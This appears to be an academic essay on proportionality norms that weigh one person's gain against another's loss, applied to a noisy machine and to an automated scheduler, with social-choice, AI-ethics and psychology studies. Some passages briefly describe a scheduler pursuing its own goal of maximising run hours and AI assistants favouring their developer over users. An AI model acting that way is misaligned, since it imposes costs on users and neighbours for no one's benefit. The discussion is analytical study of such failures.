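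The remaining step is to derive Hammond Equity from the Harm Principle, and Alcantud gives a short argument by the economist François Maniquet. Suppose society breaks Hammond Equity by preferring (10, 90) to (40, 50). By anonymity, (90, 10) is as good as (10, 90), so society also prefers (90, 10) to (40, 50). Now suppose the first person's level falls from 90 to 50 in the first outcome and from 40 to 10 in the second. That person is better off at (50, 10) than at (10, 50), so the Harm Principle requires society to prefer (50, 10). This contradicts anonymity, which requires society to rank the two outcomes equally because they differ only in who has which level.

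Lowering the 90 to 45 instead of 50 extends the argument to the Weak Harm Principle. Under that principle, society must not prefer (10, 50) to (45, 10). But (10, 50) is as good as (50, 10), which is better than (45, 10) by strong Pareto.

Hammond Equity compares two people and favours the worse-off one, whereas the Harm Principle concerns one person before and after a loss and contains no preference for equality. Lombardi and Veneziani (2009) point out in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle* that a ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and the Weak Harm Principle while always putting Ana first and considering her neighbour only to break ties. The equality comes from combining the principle with anonymity, which requires a ranking that protects Ana's position to protect anyone else who might occupy it.

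Lombardi and colleagues also describe a ranking that satisfies anonymity and the Weak Harm Principle but not Hammond Equity. It ranks distributions by how many people reach a decent standard of living, say a level of 50. It therefore ranks (100, 0) above (33, 25), although Hammond Equity requires the second to be at least as good. Raising someone from 60 to 70 doesn't change the count, so the ranking violates strong Pareto, which is why it can differ from leximin.

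If Ana or her neighbour is worse off than the other whether the machine is on or off, leximin favours that person, even when they stand to gain or lose only 0.01. A principle meant to protect individual liberty therefore sets no limit on *H* for the worse-off person and an *H* of 0 for the better-off person.

Lombardi and Veneziani (2009) explain in *An Impossibility Result for Social Welfare Relations in Infinitely-Lived Societies* that the matching principle for gains instead yields leximax, which puts the best-off person first. Leximax ranks (90, 10) above (50, 50), while leximin does the reverse. Full Non-Interference includes both principles, so no ordering can satisfy it together with anonymity and strong Pareto.

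The results are very different if the protection covers only changes of equal size. If Ana's accident had cost her 20 whether or not the building allowed the machine, the outcomes would have been (20, 60) and (10, 65), and the total would still have favoured the machine. Alcantud reports a theorem by Mariotti and Veneziani that this kind of non-interference, together with anonymity and strong Pareto, leads to adding up everyone's wellbeing, except perhaps in how it treats ties. Adding up corresponds to an *H* of 1. The multiplier therefore depends on whether the principle takes account of the size of the changes, which the theorist chooses before proving anything.

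None of these theorems determines how much noise Ana may make. The principles concern changes that affect nobody else, and her noise affects her neighbour. They also restrict only how society's ranking of the machine against a quiet night may change, not what that ranking should be. The extreme multipliers come from applying such a restriction to every possible set of levels, together with the Pareto conditions and, for leximin, anonymity.

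### Many small losses against one large loss

Society also has to decide whether small gains or losses to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show that both answers have troubling consequences. If small gains always add up, a tiny benefit to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person, which they call the tyranny of aggregation. If society refuses to allow this, it may face the tyranny of non-aggregation, where it has to give the worst-off person complete priority, so that a tiny gain to that person justifies large losses to any number of others.

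It is hard to reject complete priority for the worst-off person without letting tiny gains to many people outweigh a large loss to that person. Suppose the worst-off person stands at 30 and a very large number of people stand at 80. Someone who rejects complete priority will accept some trades in which the worst-off person loses a little, say 0.1, and a well-off person gains a lot, say 15. After 200 such trades, each with a different well-off person, the worst-off person has lost 20 and the others have gained 3,000. Now spread the 3,000 equally over 300,000 well-off people, so that each gains 0.01. Anyone who favours transfers from better-off people to worse-off ones should welcome this step. Together, the steps justify a loss of 20 to the worst-off person for a gain of 0.01 to each of 300,000 people who were already better off.

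This version of the argument assumes that each trade is still acceptable after many others. Fleurbaey and Tungodden rely instead on replication invariance, the condition that the ranking of two outcomes stays the same if we replace every person with the same number of copies. The condition is appealing because a choice that is right for one village should also be right for two identical villages that face it together.

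Most people seem to want to avoid both tyrannies. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) tested this with a questionnaire, and a majority of participants rejected each tyranny. The paper notes that one can consistently reject both, but perhaps only by giving up some other standard principle. Relevance, which lets small claims count only against claims of similar strength, is an attempt to reject both, but it can lead to circular rankings.

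A norm that adds up every loss is aggregative, so it can forbid Ana to run her machine if enough lights flicker. This is easy to accept when she stands to gain an evening's work, but much harder when she is very badly off and the machine is keeping her alive. Anyone who exempts cases of death or serious injury should expect the exemption to fit badly with the rest of the norm, because the theorem makes it unlikely that a single ranking can handle both kinds of case as most people would like.

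### Can one ordering give different people different permissions?

With *H* at 5, Ana may either run her machine, at a cost of 30 to her neighbour, or leave it off. A caretaker with no stake in the matter should leave it off, because the neighbour's cost of 30 is more than Ana's gain of 10. Ana and the caretaker face the same two outcomes, but only Ana is permitted to run the machine.

If everyone had to choose the outcome that ranks highest socially, Ana and the caretaker would always have the same duty. They could be free to choose either outcome only if the two were tied, and ties cannot represent Ana's permission. When running the machine costs her neighbour 30, she may run it or not as long as it gains her at least 6. A night on which she gains 6 would therefore have to tie with a quiet night, and so would a night on which she gains 7, so these two nights would also tie with each other.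 But Ana is better off on the second night and her neighbour is no worse off, so by strong Pareto it must rank higher.

We could instead give each person a separate ranking. Ana's would count her own gain five times, so her 10 would become 50 and outweigh the 30, and her neighbour's would count his own loss five times. But the two rankings would order the outcomes of the same night differently, so neither could serve as the ranking for society, and people who each follow their own ranking can defeat one another's aims in the way Parfit described. Ana's ranking would also require her to run the machine, rather than merely permit her to.

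Scheffler's prerogative instead keeps one impartial ranking and adds an allowance for the agent, so Ana and the caretaker can have different permissions without having different rankings. But besides the ordering, we have to know how much worse the chosen outcome is and whose sacrifice is at stake. The prerogative also doesn't solve the problem of ten noisy households if the allowance is large.

A society could also use its ordering to choose the norm itself, by comparing what happens when everyone follows each version. Suppose each household's work is worth 10, 20 or 40 on any given night, equally often, and each machine causes the others a loss of 30 whenever it runs. The table shows what each household gains or loses over three typical nights.

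| *H* | When do the machines run? | Own gain | Loss from others | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | when the work is worth 40 | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| 5 | every night | 70 | 90 | −20 |

Every household does best with an *H* of 1, so any ordering that satisfies weak Pareto will rank that version of the norm highest, whether the ordering adds up wellbeing or puts the worst-off first. Households may still act differently on the same night under that version, since one with work worth 40 may run its machine while one with work worth 10 may not.

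The table leaves out any value in being free to work without first estimating what the neighbours will lose. Philosophers who defend a wide range of permissible acts think this freedom matters in itself. On this street, the freedom would have to be worth 10 a night to each household to make an *H* of 5 as good as an *H* of 1. The work itself is worth 10 on a third of the nights.

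## Writing the norm as a rule for an autonomous agent

Suppose Ana stops deciding each night for herself and leaves the choice to a scheduler, a program that decides when her machine runs and at what setting. Running it loudly at night gains her 10 and costs her neighbour 30. Running it quietly at night gains her 8 and costs him 6. Waiting until daytime, when he is out, gains her 5 and costs him nothing. A person can follow a proportionality norm by rough judgment, but a program needs a definite rule. Whoever writes that rule has to settle whose gain counts as *b* before choosing a multiplier.

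### The machine's gain, the user's and the developer's

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, distinguish four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On their account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. The system's goals or the developer's may come before the interests of the user or society, the user may benefit at society's expense, or society at the user's. They also include cases where the system harms the user or society and nobody gains. A scheduler that always chose the loud setting would favour the user over society, while one that never ran the machine after dark, for the sake of some collective goal, might favour society over the user.

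The scheduler's own gain should normally be set to 0. Gabriel and colleagues assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing, and if nothing can be good or bad for the scheduler, it has no wellbeing to measure. It may still have goals in a looser sense. If its developer trained it to maximise the hours the machine runs, it may keep the machine running when Ana no longer needs the work. Those extra hours raise the scheduler's score without improving anyone's wellbeing, so they cannot justify any cost to the neighbour.

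Suppose the developer sells spare parts as well as the scheduler, and running loud wears parts out faster, which is worth 3 to the developer. With *H* at 5, each setting's score is its gain times 5, minus its cost. On Ana's gains alone, loud scores 20 and quiet scores 34. If the developer's 3 also counts as part of *b*, loud scores 35 and beats quiet. But the scheduler's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, is Ana and not the developer. The developer's gain may count at ordinary weight, like anyone else's, which raises loud only to 23.

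It is less obvious that Ana's gain keeps its multiplier when a program acts for her. On one view, only the person who would bear the cost may apply the multiplier. The scheduler has no more at stake than a bystander, so on this view it should weigh gains and losses equally, even if Ana could rightly have pressed the switch herself.

That cannot be quite right, because she could avoid the restriction by using a timer. If she may run the machine at midnight, she may set a timer for midnight, and a scheduler that carries out her instructions is a more complicated timer. The comparison gets weaker as the program makes more choices that Ana neither made nor foresaw. Her multiplier represents a permission she doesn't have to use, and she might prefer to work in the daytime, giving up 3 to spare her neighbour 6. A program that uses her whole permission every night makes that decision without asking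 her. It would be better to start *H* at 1 and let Ana raise it, up to the limit that would apply if she ran the machine herself.

We may forgive a driver who panics and swerves into a cyclist, but such an excuse does not justify programming a car to swerve. Public authorities may also have less freedom than the people they regulate. A driver may put her own life first, within limits, whereas a government has to treat its citizens' lives as equally important. It might therefore refuse to approve a car that puts its passengers first, even where they could permissibly do so themselves.

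### Where the multiplier comes from

A developer who has the program copy what people do, instead of choosing a multiplier, still has to judge whether those people behave well. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that facts about how people behave don't by themselves show how anyone ought to behave. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. If it had learned from the jostling crowds on a New York street, it might have become a "demon wheelchair". The method worked because the pedestrians it observed happened to behave well.

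On their view, ethical principles set the conditions an act must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. The scheduler can learn from observation how badly the neighbour sleeps and how much work Ana gets done. These facts help determine *c* and *b*, but not *H*.

Gabriel and colleagues would not leave the multiplier to the developer either. They think people can often tell by intuition that an assistant has gone wrong, but that proportionality ultimately depends on principles with public support. They suggest finding these through democratic deliberation, among other methods. They accept that an assistant may be somewhat partial to its user, but doubt that we should always balance one person's benefit against another's harm, because people have rights, such as the right to privacy. An author could apply both ideas by setting *H* at 0 for losses that violate a right and asking the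 residents to agree on a figure for the rest.

The rules that AI companies publish for their general-purpose models leave much of this to judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks the model to consider how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Anthropic also sets a stricter standard for harm the model causes directly than for harm that other people freely go on to cause. It forbids a few acts whatever the benefit, which amounts to an *H* of 0. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI bars its models from treating the company's revenue or self-preservation as goals in themselves, so neither could count towards *b*. Neither company gives a number for ordinary cases, so a model would have to judge whether a loss of 30 is too much for a gain of 10.

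### Acting for one user or for all of them

If every household on the street buys the scheduler, its designer decides for all of them at once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether such a program acts as a proxy for a low-level agent, such as the individual user, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls many copies. She calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that the answer matters in practice when outcomes are uncertain.

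In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people facing this choice once would save the one for certain, which Thoma finds neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer might have to settle a hundred independent choices of this kind in advance. Always taking the certain option then looks unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has a less than half a per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

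The same reversal occurs with harm. A self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200.

Thoma sees some case for letting users choose, because reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept and it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices they would have rejected. But designers decide all the cases together, and a cautious design will almost certainly lead to more deaths. If designers decide, however, companies or governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make. Thoma leaves the problem open but insists that a designer has to adopt either the user's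 perspective or the designer's, because the two can require different programs.

Noise on a street is an easier case, because the users can have their own reasons to accept a common setting. Thoma cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument that owners of cars with adjustable ethics settings may each choose a selfish setting, even though all would prefer everyone to choose an altruistic one.

Suppose ten households with the same figures as Ana use copies of her scheduler, and the losses add up and fall evenly. If every copy chooses quiet nights, each household gains 8 and loses 6, ending up 2 better off than with no machines running. If every copy waits for daytime, each household ends up 5 better off. Running at quiet times of night may look considerate when one household does it, but it leaves everyone worse off than waiting for daytime when the whole street does it. A designer who expects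 to sell to the whole street should set *H* at 1, although this makes every copy wait for daytime only under some forms of the rule.

### Five forms of the rule

With leaving the machine off as the baseline, the scheduler could follow any of these rules:

- **Weighted sum:** choose the option with the largest *H* × *b* − *c*.
- **Cap against doing nothing:** apply the simple norm, *c* ≤ *H* × *b*, then choose the largest gain that remains.
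- **Cap against every alternative:** apply the necessity check, *c* − *c′* ≤ *H* × (*b* − *b′*), against every less harmful alternative, then choose the largest gain that remains.
- **Ranked priorities:** choose the smallest cost, and consider the gain only to break ties.
- **Harm-averse objective:** choose the largest total wellbeing after subtracting an extra penalty, *λ*, for each unit of harm.

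The table shows scores for the rules that use them, and which options the other rules allow. When losses are certain, a penalty of 1 in the harm-averse objective makes each unit of harm count twice, which corresponds to an *H* of 0.5.

| Rule | *H* | Loud (10, 30) | Quiet (8, 6) | Daytime (5, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 20 | 34 | 25 | quiet |
| Weighted sum | 1 | −20 | 2 | 5 | daytime |
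| Cap against doing nothing | 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed | loud |
| Cap against doing nothing | 1 | ruled out | allowed | allowed | quiet |
| Cap against every alternative | 5 | ruled out | allowed | allowed | quiet |
| Cap against every alternative | 1 | ruled out | ruled out | allowed | daytime |
| Ranked priorities | none | third | second | first | daytime |
| Harm-averse objective, *λ* = 1 | 0.5 | −50 | −4 | 5 | daytime |

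The cap measured against doing nothing has the same flaw as the simple norm: it permits the loud setting when *H* is 5. A person following this rule might still choose the quiet setting out of kindness, but a program that maximises the gain within the cap will go as close to the limit as it can, so the flaw matters more in a program.

When *H* is constant, the weighted sum and the cap against every alternative lead to the same choice, except in ties. Any option more harmful than the highest-scoring one has a lower score, so its extra gain is too small to justify its extra harm, and the cap rules it out. A less harmful option cannot offer a larger gain, because it would then have the higher score. The highest-scoring option therefore has the largest gain among those the cap allows.

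Even so, with *H* at 5, the weighted sum allows only quiet nights, whereas the cap also allows daytime. If Ana wants to be more considerate than the norm requires, she can tell the program to choose daytime without breaking the cap. The cap therefore keeps the norm a permission, and picking the largest gain is only a default that Ana can change.

Ranked priorities are easy to check but ignore how much anyone gains. The scheduler would wait for daytime even if that gained Ana only 0.01, because avoiding a loss of 6 comes before any gain. If the order were reversed, it would choose loud however much the noise harmed the neighbour. Adding thresholds makes the ranking more moderate. If the scheduler first ruled out any loss above 10 to one person and then chose the largest gain, it would choose quiet, but it would also allow a loss of 9 for a gain of 0.01. Ranking works best for the few losses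 that nobody should trade for convenience. For example, a designer could put fire safety first and apply the cap against every alternative to the noise.

### Counterfactual harm and harm aversion

The weighted sum uses average losses, which can hide how often someone suffers. Suppose the quiet machine leaves the neighbour 20 better off on half the nights, by drowning out traffic, and 32 worse off on the other half, by keeping him awake. His average loss is still 6. A rule based only on averages treats this the same as a steady loss of 6 every night.

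Richens and colleagues count these losses separately. For an action *a* in circumstances *x* that leads to an outcome *y*, they define the harm by comparison with a default action *ā*. If there is a list of possible outcomes, the definition is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

where *U* is the person's utility and the sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default might have produced. The calculation has three steps:

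1. Use what actually happened to work out which background conditions were likely.
2. Under those conditions, work out what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action.
3. Count the shortfall wherever the person would have been better off, and count 0 wherever the person would not.

In the traffic example, with the machine off as the default, the expected harm is half of 32, or 16. The expected benefit, which they define in the same way, is half of 20, or 10. The benefit minus the harm is always the change in expected utility, here −6. To make an agent care about the difference, they replace *U* with

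*V* = *U* − *λ* × *h*

where *λ* is the agent's harm aversion. The agent will then accept one more unit of harm only for at least 1 + *λ* units of benefit.

In their formula, *U* and *h* both concern the user, so a scheduler that used it unchanged would protect Ana and ignore her neighbour. To protect him, *U* has to cover both people's wellbeing and *h* has to include his losses. With *λ* at 0.25, a quiet night then scores 8 − 1.25 × 6 = 0.5 if he always loses 6. If he gains 20 on half the nights and loses 32 on the other half, the average score is 8 + 10 − 1.25 × 16 = −2, which is worse than leaving the machine off.

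When the neighbour's loss is certain, *H* is 1 / (1 + *λ*), so any positive aversion sets *H* below 1. Setting *H* at 5 would require a *λ* of −0.8, and Richens and colleagues call an agent with a negative *λ* harm-seeking. Their objective suits a doctor or a financial adviser better than someone who is permitted to favour herself. To include that permission, an author has to give Ana's gain extra weight in *U*.

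They show how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution with the example of Alice, an investor who has put $80 into the stock market. She expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variation in the return never adds the $10 and may cancel the investment, because it treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each result with leaving the investment alone. It never lowers Alice's expected return, and it either adds the $10 or enlarges the investment, depending on *λ*.

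They also applied the objective to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model based on randomised trials. Harm meant doing worse than with no drug. With a *λ* of 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the most effective dose, a reduction that gave up only 2 per cent of the expected benefit removed 90 per cent of the expected harm. This suggests that agents can sometimes avoid most of the harm while giving up little of the benefit. But the result is a calculation from a model, and they didn't treat patients with the lower doses to check it.

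Richens and colleagues also prove that harm aversion cannot in general be encoded in an ordinary reward. Suppose a developer penalises actions and outcomes that tend to go with harm. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that the agent will choose needlessly harmful actions, even if the developer retrains it with the same reward. The harm-averse objective avoids this in every environment, but only if the agent has a correct causal model and the right default action. A scheduler would need to know how the neighbour would have slept without the machine, which it cannot fully determine from any record of his actual nights.

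### Systems and their tests

Some researchers have programmed the doctrine of double effect, which permits certain harmful side effects but not the same harms as means. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord wrote its conditions in a formal logic in 2017, so that software could prove whether an act satisfied them. They tested the software on trolley problems, where it allowed diverting the trolley but not pushing a man in front of it. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel later extended such checks to whole plans.

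In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version, the net good of an act must exceed a positive threshold *γ*. If the only effects are the agent's gain and the cost to others, the condition is *b* − *c* > *γ*, which depends on a difference rather than a ratio. With *γ* at 1, a gain of 1,000 can justify a loss of 990, but a gain of 1.5 cannot justify a loss of 0.6. The rule is therefore strictest, relative to the gain, when the stakes are small. A proportionality norm that permits minor nuisances more readily than grave harms must instead be strictest when the stakes are large.

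Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" for self-driving cars that would let passengers choose how the car weighs their lives against other people's. At one end the car puts its passengers first, in the middle it treats everyone equally, and at the other end it puts other people first. Turning the knob amounts to choosing *H*, from no limit through 1 down to 0. The knob makes this choice visible, and a regulator could allow only part of the range. But passengers may well choose the selfish settings that Gogoll and Müller warned about.

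Other researchers let agents learn from rewards. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, placed four simulated agents in a garden where they could gather berries, eat them or throw them to one another. Each agent's health declined over time, and the agent died if its health reached zero. Their RAWL·E agents follow maximin, the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. An agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 when it raises the lowest level of wellbeing, and a penalty of 0.4 when it could have done so but did not.

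In one version, each agent could harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with RAWL·E agents and 2,000 with ordinary learning agents. The worst-off agent's wellbeing averaged 10.82 among the RAWL·E agents and 7.18 among the others. Total wellbeing was also higher among the RAWL·E agents, at 59.80 compared with 51.50. They more often learned to throw berries when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. They also ate more berries in total, but that difference was not statistically significant.

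Part of the improvement may come simply from a lower reward for eating. Woodgate and colleagues gave the RAWL·E agents 0.8 for eating a berry and the ordinary agents 1.0, to keep the RAWL·E agents from collecting more reward overall. Both kinds received 0.5 for throwing a berry, so throwing was more attractive relative to eating for the RAWL·E agents even without the maximin reward. A comparison with agents that had the lower eating reward but no maximin reward would separate the two effects.

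The reward has a larger defect as a proportionality norm. The penalty is 0.4 whether the worst-off agent misses a tiny improvement or a vital one. Eating a berry is worth 0.8, so an agent still gains 0.4 by eating when it should have helped. If Ana's scheduler learned from such a penalty, any gain worth more than 0.4 could outweigh a loss of any size. The scheduler would also ignore losses to a neighbour who was not the worst-off person in the building.

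Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, built agents called PriENE that average the rewards from several principles. One principle rewards a higher total, another a higher minimum and a third more equal shares. Each agent also seeks berries for itself. The table gives their preliminary results from 1,000 simulations. Inequality runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1.

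| What the agents follow | Inequality | Fewest berries | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
| Highest total | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| Highest minimum | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Equal shares | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| Average of the principles (PriENE) | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 |

Averaging did well. Agents that followed the highest-minimum principle hardly raised the minimum above what selfish agents achieved, yet they produced the largest total. An agent that learns from a reward may not bring about the result the reward describes, partly because the other agents are learning at the same time. Designers who put a proportionality norm into a reward should therefore measure the ratio of cost to gain in the agents' actual behavior.

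### How the rules fail

Ana can defeat most of these rules by exaggerating her own gain. With *H* at 5, the weighted sum chooses quiet by 34 to 20. If she tells the scheduler that loud running is worth 13 to her instead of 10, loud scores 35 and wins. The cap against every alternative starts to allow loud running at the same reported gain. If she inflated all her gains by the same factor, it would have to exceed 2.4 to get the same result. She can therefore cheat most easily by misreporting how the settings compare. The scheduler could estimate the gain from how much work Ana finishes at each setting rather than ask her. Ranked priorities that put the neighbour's loss first are immune, because they consider her gain only in a tie.

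Choosing a convenient baseline can achieve the same result without false figures. Suppose the manufacturer makes loud running the machine's default setting, so that doing nothing means a loud night. Loud running then causes the neighbour no loss relative to the baseline, and the cap against doing nothing always allows it. The weighted sum and the cap against every alternative are safer, because changing the baseline changes the neighbour's loss by the same amount for every option, so the differences between options stay the same. But they lose this advantage if the program counts the neighbour's losses and ignores his gains.

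The harm-averse objective also depends on the default action. Suppose the work cannot wait until daytime and *λ* is 1. If the default is to leave the machine off, quiet running scores −4, so the scheduler leaves the machine off. If the default is loud running, quiet running causes the neighbour no harm and scores 2, so the scheduler runs the machine quietly. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the formula. Under a norm that limits harm to other people, neither the user nor a manufacturer that profits from the noise should make that choice.

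The author also has to decide which effects of an action to include. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man and thereby prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Many people think the first thief harmed her victim but the shooter did not. Those people are ignoring the effect on the second thief in the first case and including the effect on the torturer in the second. A program can't make this choice from the causal model alone, so its author has to specify it.

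No rule counts harm to people the program does not know about. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an agent's expected harm by the agent's internal model of the world, so the expected harm to anyone missing from that model is 0. Suppose the neighbour's daughter sleeps in the next room and loses 12 when the machine runs quietly. The true harm of a quiet night is then 18, its score falls to 22, and the scheduler should wait for daytime, which scores 25. A careful designer would have the program assume that someone sleeps in every adjoining bedroom until it learns otherwise. Ana would sometimes give up work to protect an empty room, but she could correct that mistake more easily than the daughter could correct the program's assumption that her room was empty.

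Pre-emption can also lead copies of the same program to undercount their harm. If Ana and the tenant above her both use the scheduler, each copy can count its own harm as 0 because the other machine would run anyway. The designer can prevent this by having each copy calculate its harm as if the other machine were off.

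## Measuring the ratio that people and AI models apply

To find the ratio that people apply, or that a program applies after learning from rewards or human writing, we have to change the gain and the loss and see what they choose or what they call acceptable. We can't read the ratio from a line of code, as we could if a designer had written it into a scheduler as a multiplier.

### Finding the switch point

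Suppose a researcher asks people whether an owner may run a machine that gains her 10 if her neighbour loses 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. A respondent who says yes up to 20 and no from 30 applies a multiplier between 2 and 3. People give inconsistent answers near their limit, so the researcher can ask each question several times and take the limit to be the loss at which the answers split evenly.

One switch point does not show that the respondent uses a ratio, because three rules would produce a switch at 25 when the gain is 10. The rules give different switch points only when the gain changes.

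| Rule | Switch when the gain is 10 | Switch when the gain is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The loss may be at most 2.5 times the gain | 25 | 100 |
| The loss may exceed the gain by at most 15 | 25 | 55 |
| The loss may never exceed 25 | 25 | 25 |

Animal researchers look for a similar point, called the break point, by requiring two responses for a reward, then four, then eight, until the animal stops working. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues adapted the idea to simulated agents in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023). A tall agent could pick fruit that was out of a short agent's reach, and a wider strip of desert between two patches of fruit made helping more burdensome. As the desert widened, agents whose training rewarded them partly for the other's success kept helping more steadily than agents with more selfish rewards.

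An agent that ignores all costs would also pass this test, so Mao and colleagues ask for a second measurement to show that the agent does respond to cost when nothing moral is at stake. So far, their results distinguish the agents only on the first measurement.

### The welfare tradeoff ratio

Psychologists have their own name for the weight a person gives to someone else. *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs*, a paper on aggression online, defines the welfare tradeoff ratio (WTR) as the value one person places on another's welfare relative to their own. Person A will do something that benefits A by *b* and costs you *c* if

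*b* > WTR × *c*

Dividing by the WTR gives *c* < (1 / WTR) × *b*, so the multiplier is 1 / WTR. Someone with a WTR of 0.2 has a multiplier of 5. A WTR of 1 means impartial weighing, and a WTR of 2 gives a multiplier of 0.5. At a WTR of 0, there is no limit on *c*. A considerate person therefore has a high WTR and a low multiplier.

The usual way to measure the ratio is with money. In an example from *Why Motive Matters*, a person chooses between $5 for herself and $10 for a friend, then between $10 for herself and $10 for the friend, then between $15 for herself and $10 for the friend. If she gives up the $5 and the $10 but keeps the $15, her ratio is between 1 and 1.5, so her multiplier is between 0.67 and 1. If she keeps even the $5, her multiplier is above 2.

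These choices measure the aid multiplier, *M*, because the friend only misses out on $10. They are weak evidence of whether she would take $10 out of his wallet. The amounts are also in dollars, whereas the definition uses biological fitness and a proportionality norm uses wellbeing. If the friend is poor and $10 matters three times as much to him as to her, a switch at $10 means that she accepts a loss to his wellbeing three times the size of the gain to hers.

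The ratio depends on which two people are involved, since a person may value a friend more than a stranger. A norm for a whole street needs a figure that does not depend on who likes whom. A ratio measured between friends would give Ana too little leeway if it were applied to strangers, and one measured between strangers would give her friends too little protection.

### Anger at large losses for small gains

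People also apply a ratio when someone else benefits at their expense. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory that anger is a way to bargain for better treatment. On this theory, people get angry when somebody's behaviour reveals too low a welfare tradeoff ratio towards them, and the anger pushes that person to raise it.

The Center for Evolutionary Psychology in Santa Barbara, where several of the researchers worked, uses the example of a ruined scarf to explain the idea. If I ruin your scarf to gain a very large benefit, I may still value your welfare highly. If I ruin it by wiping ketchup off my face because I am too lazy to reach for a napkin, I have shown that I care little about your welfare, even though your loss is the same.

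Sell and colleagues ran 23 experiments in six cultures, including a group of foragers in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Participants judged that anger would be stronger when the cost was large and when the offender gained little by imposing it. Offenders who wanted to calm an angry person tended to argue that the cost had been small. The cost and the offender's gain are *c* and *b* in *c* ≤ *k* × *b*, and the agreement across cultures suggests that the practice of weighing one against the other extends beyond philosophers and rich countries.

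Participants also expected more anger when the offender had known who would be harmed. The ratio does not capture this, because Ana's neighbour loses 30 whether or not she knew he would be the one harmed. There is a similar dispute over whether a loss counts for more once we know who will bear it.

The experiments show that anger rises with *c* and falls with *b*, but this would be true at any finite multiplier above 0, so they do not establish which multiplier people apply. Anger also need not match a judgment that an act is wrong. If anger serves to win better treatment, an angry person has reason to demand more than an impartial rule would give them. Ana's neighbour is likely to name a lower multiplier than Ana, so a fair survey would ask people about the noise without telling them which flat is theirs.

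### Money against electric shocks

To measure *H*, an experiment has to let people harm someone. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) used painful electric shocks in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. According to *Modeling Morality in 3-D*, one participant is randomly assigned to be the decider and another to be the receiver, who stays anonymous. The decider chooses between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The decider always gets the money, but the shocks go to the decider in some trials and to the receiver in others.

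Each decider thus reveals two prices, one for a shock to herself and one for a shock to a stranger. Suppose she will take an extra shock for 40 cents but wants 50 cents to give one to the stranger. She values the loss from a shock at 40 cents but causes the stranger that loss only for a gain of 50, so her *H* is 40 / 50, or 0.8. This is neater than comparing dollars because she has priced the same kind of loss for herself, though it still assumes that a shock hurts the stranger as much as it hurts her.

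In two studies, Crockett and colleagues found that most people gave up more money to reduce a stranger's pain than to reduce their own. For most participants, *H* was therefore below 1, which psychologists call hyperaltruism. Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014), a reposted university press release, says the same people were "much more selfish" in another task, where they could donate to charity.

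Separate multipliers for harming and for failing to help would predict this pattern. But a charity's beneficiaries also differ from a stranger in the next room in other ways, so the contrast alone does not prove that people distinguish between doing and allowing harm. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* tests that distinction more directly with a later version of the shock task. One option took effect if the decider pressed nothing for six seconds. Pressing a key brought more shocks and more money in half the trials, and doing nothing did so in the other half. A researcher can therefore compare the price of causing a shock with the price of letting one happen while the people, the money and the pain stay the same.

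In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) repeated the main finding and added the reverse choice. Participants again gave up money to spare someone else from shocks, but they were very unwilling to take shocks themselves so that someone else would benefit. Volz and colleagues call this egoistically biased altruism. The participants had a low *H* and a high *M*, as do most people when asked about the trolley, since they would neither push a stranger in front of it nor jump.

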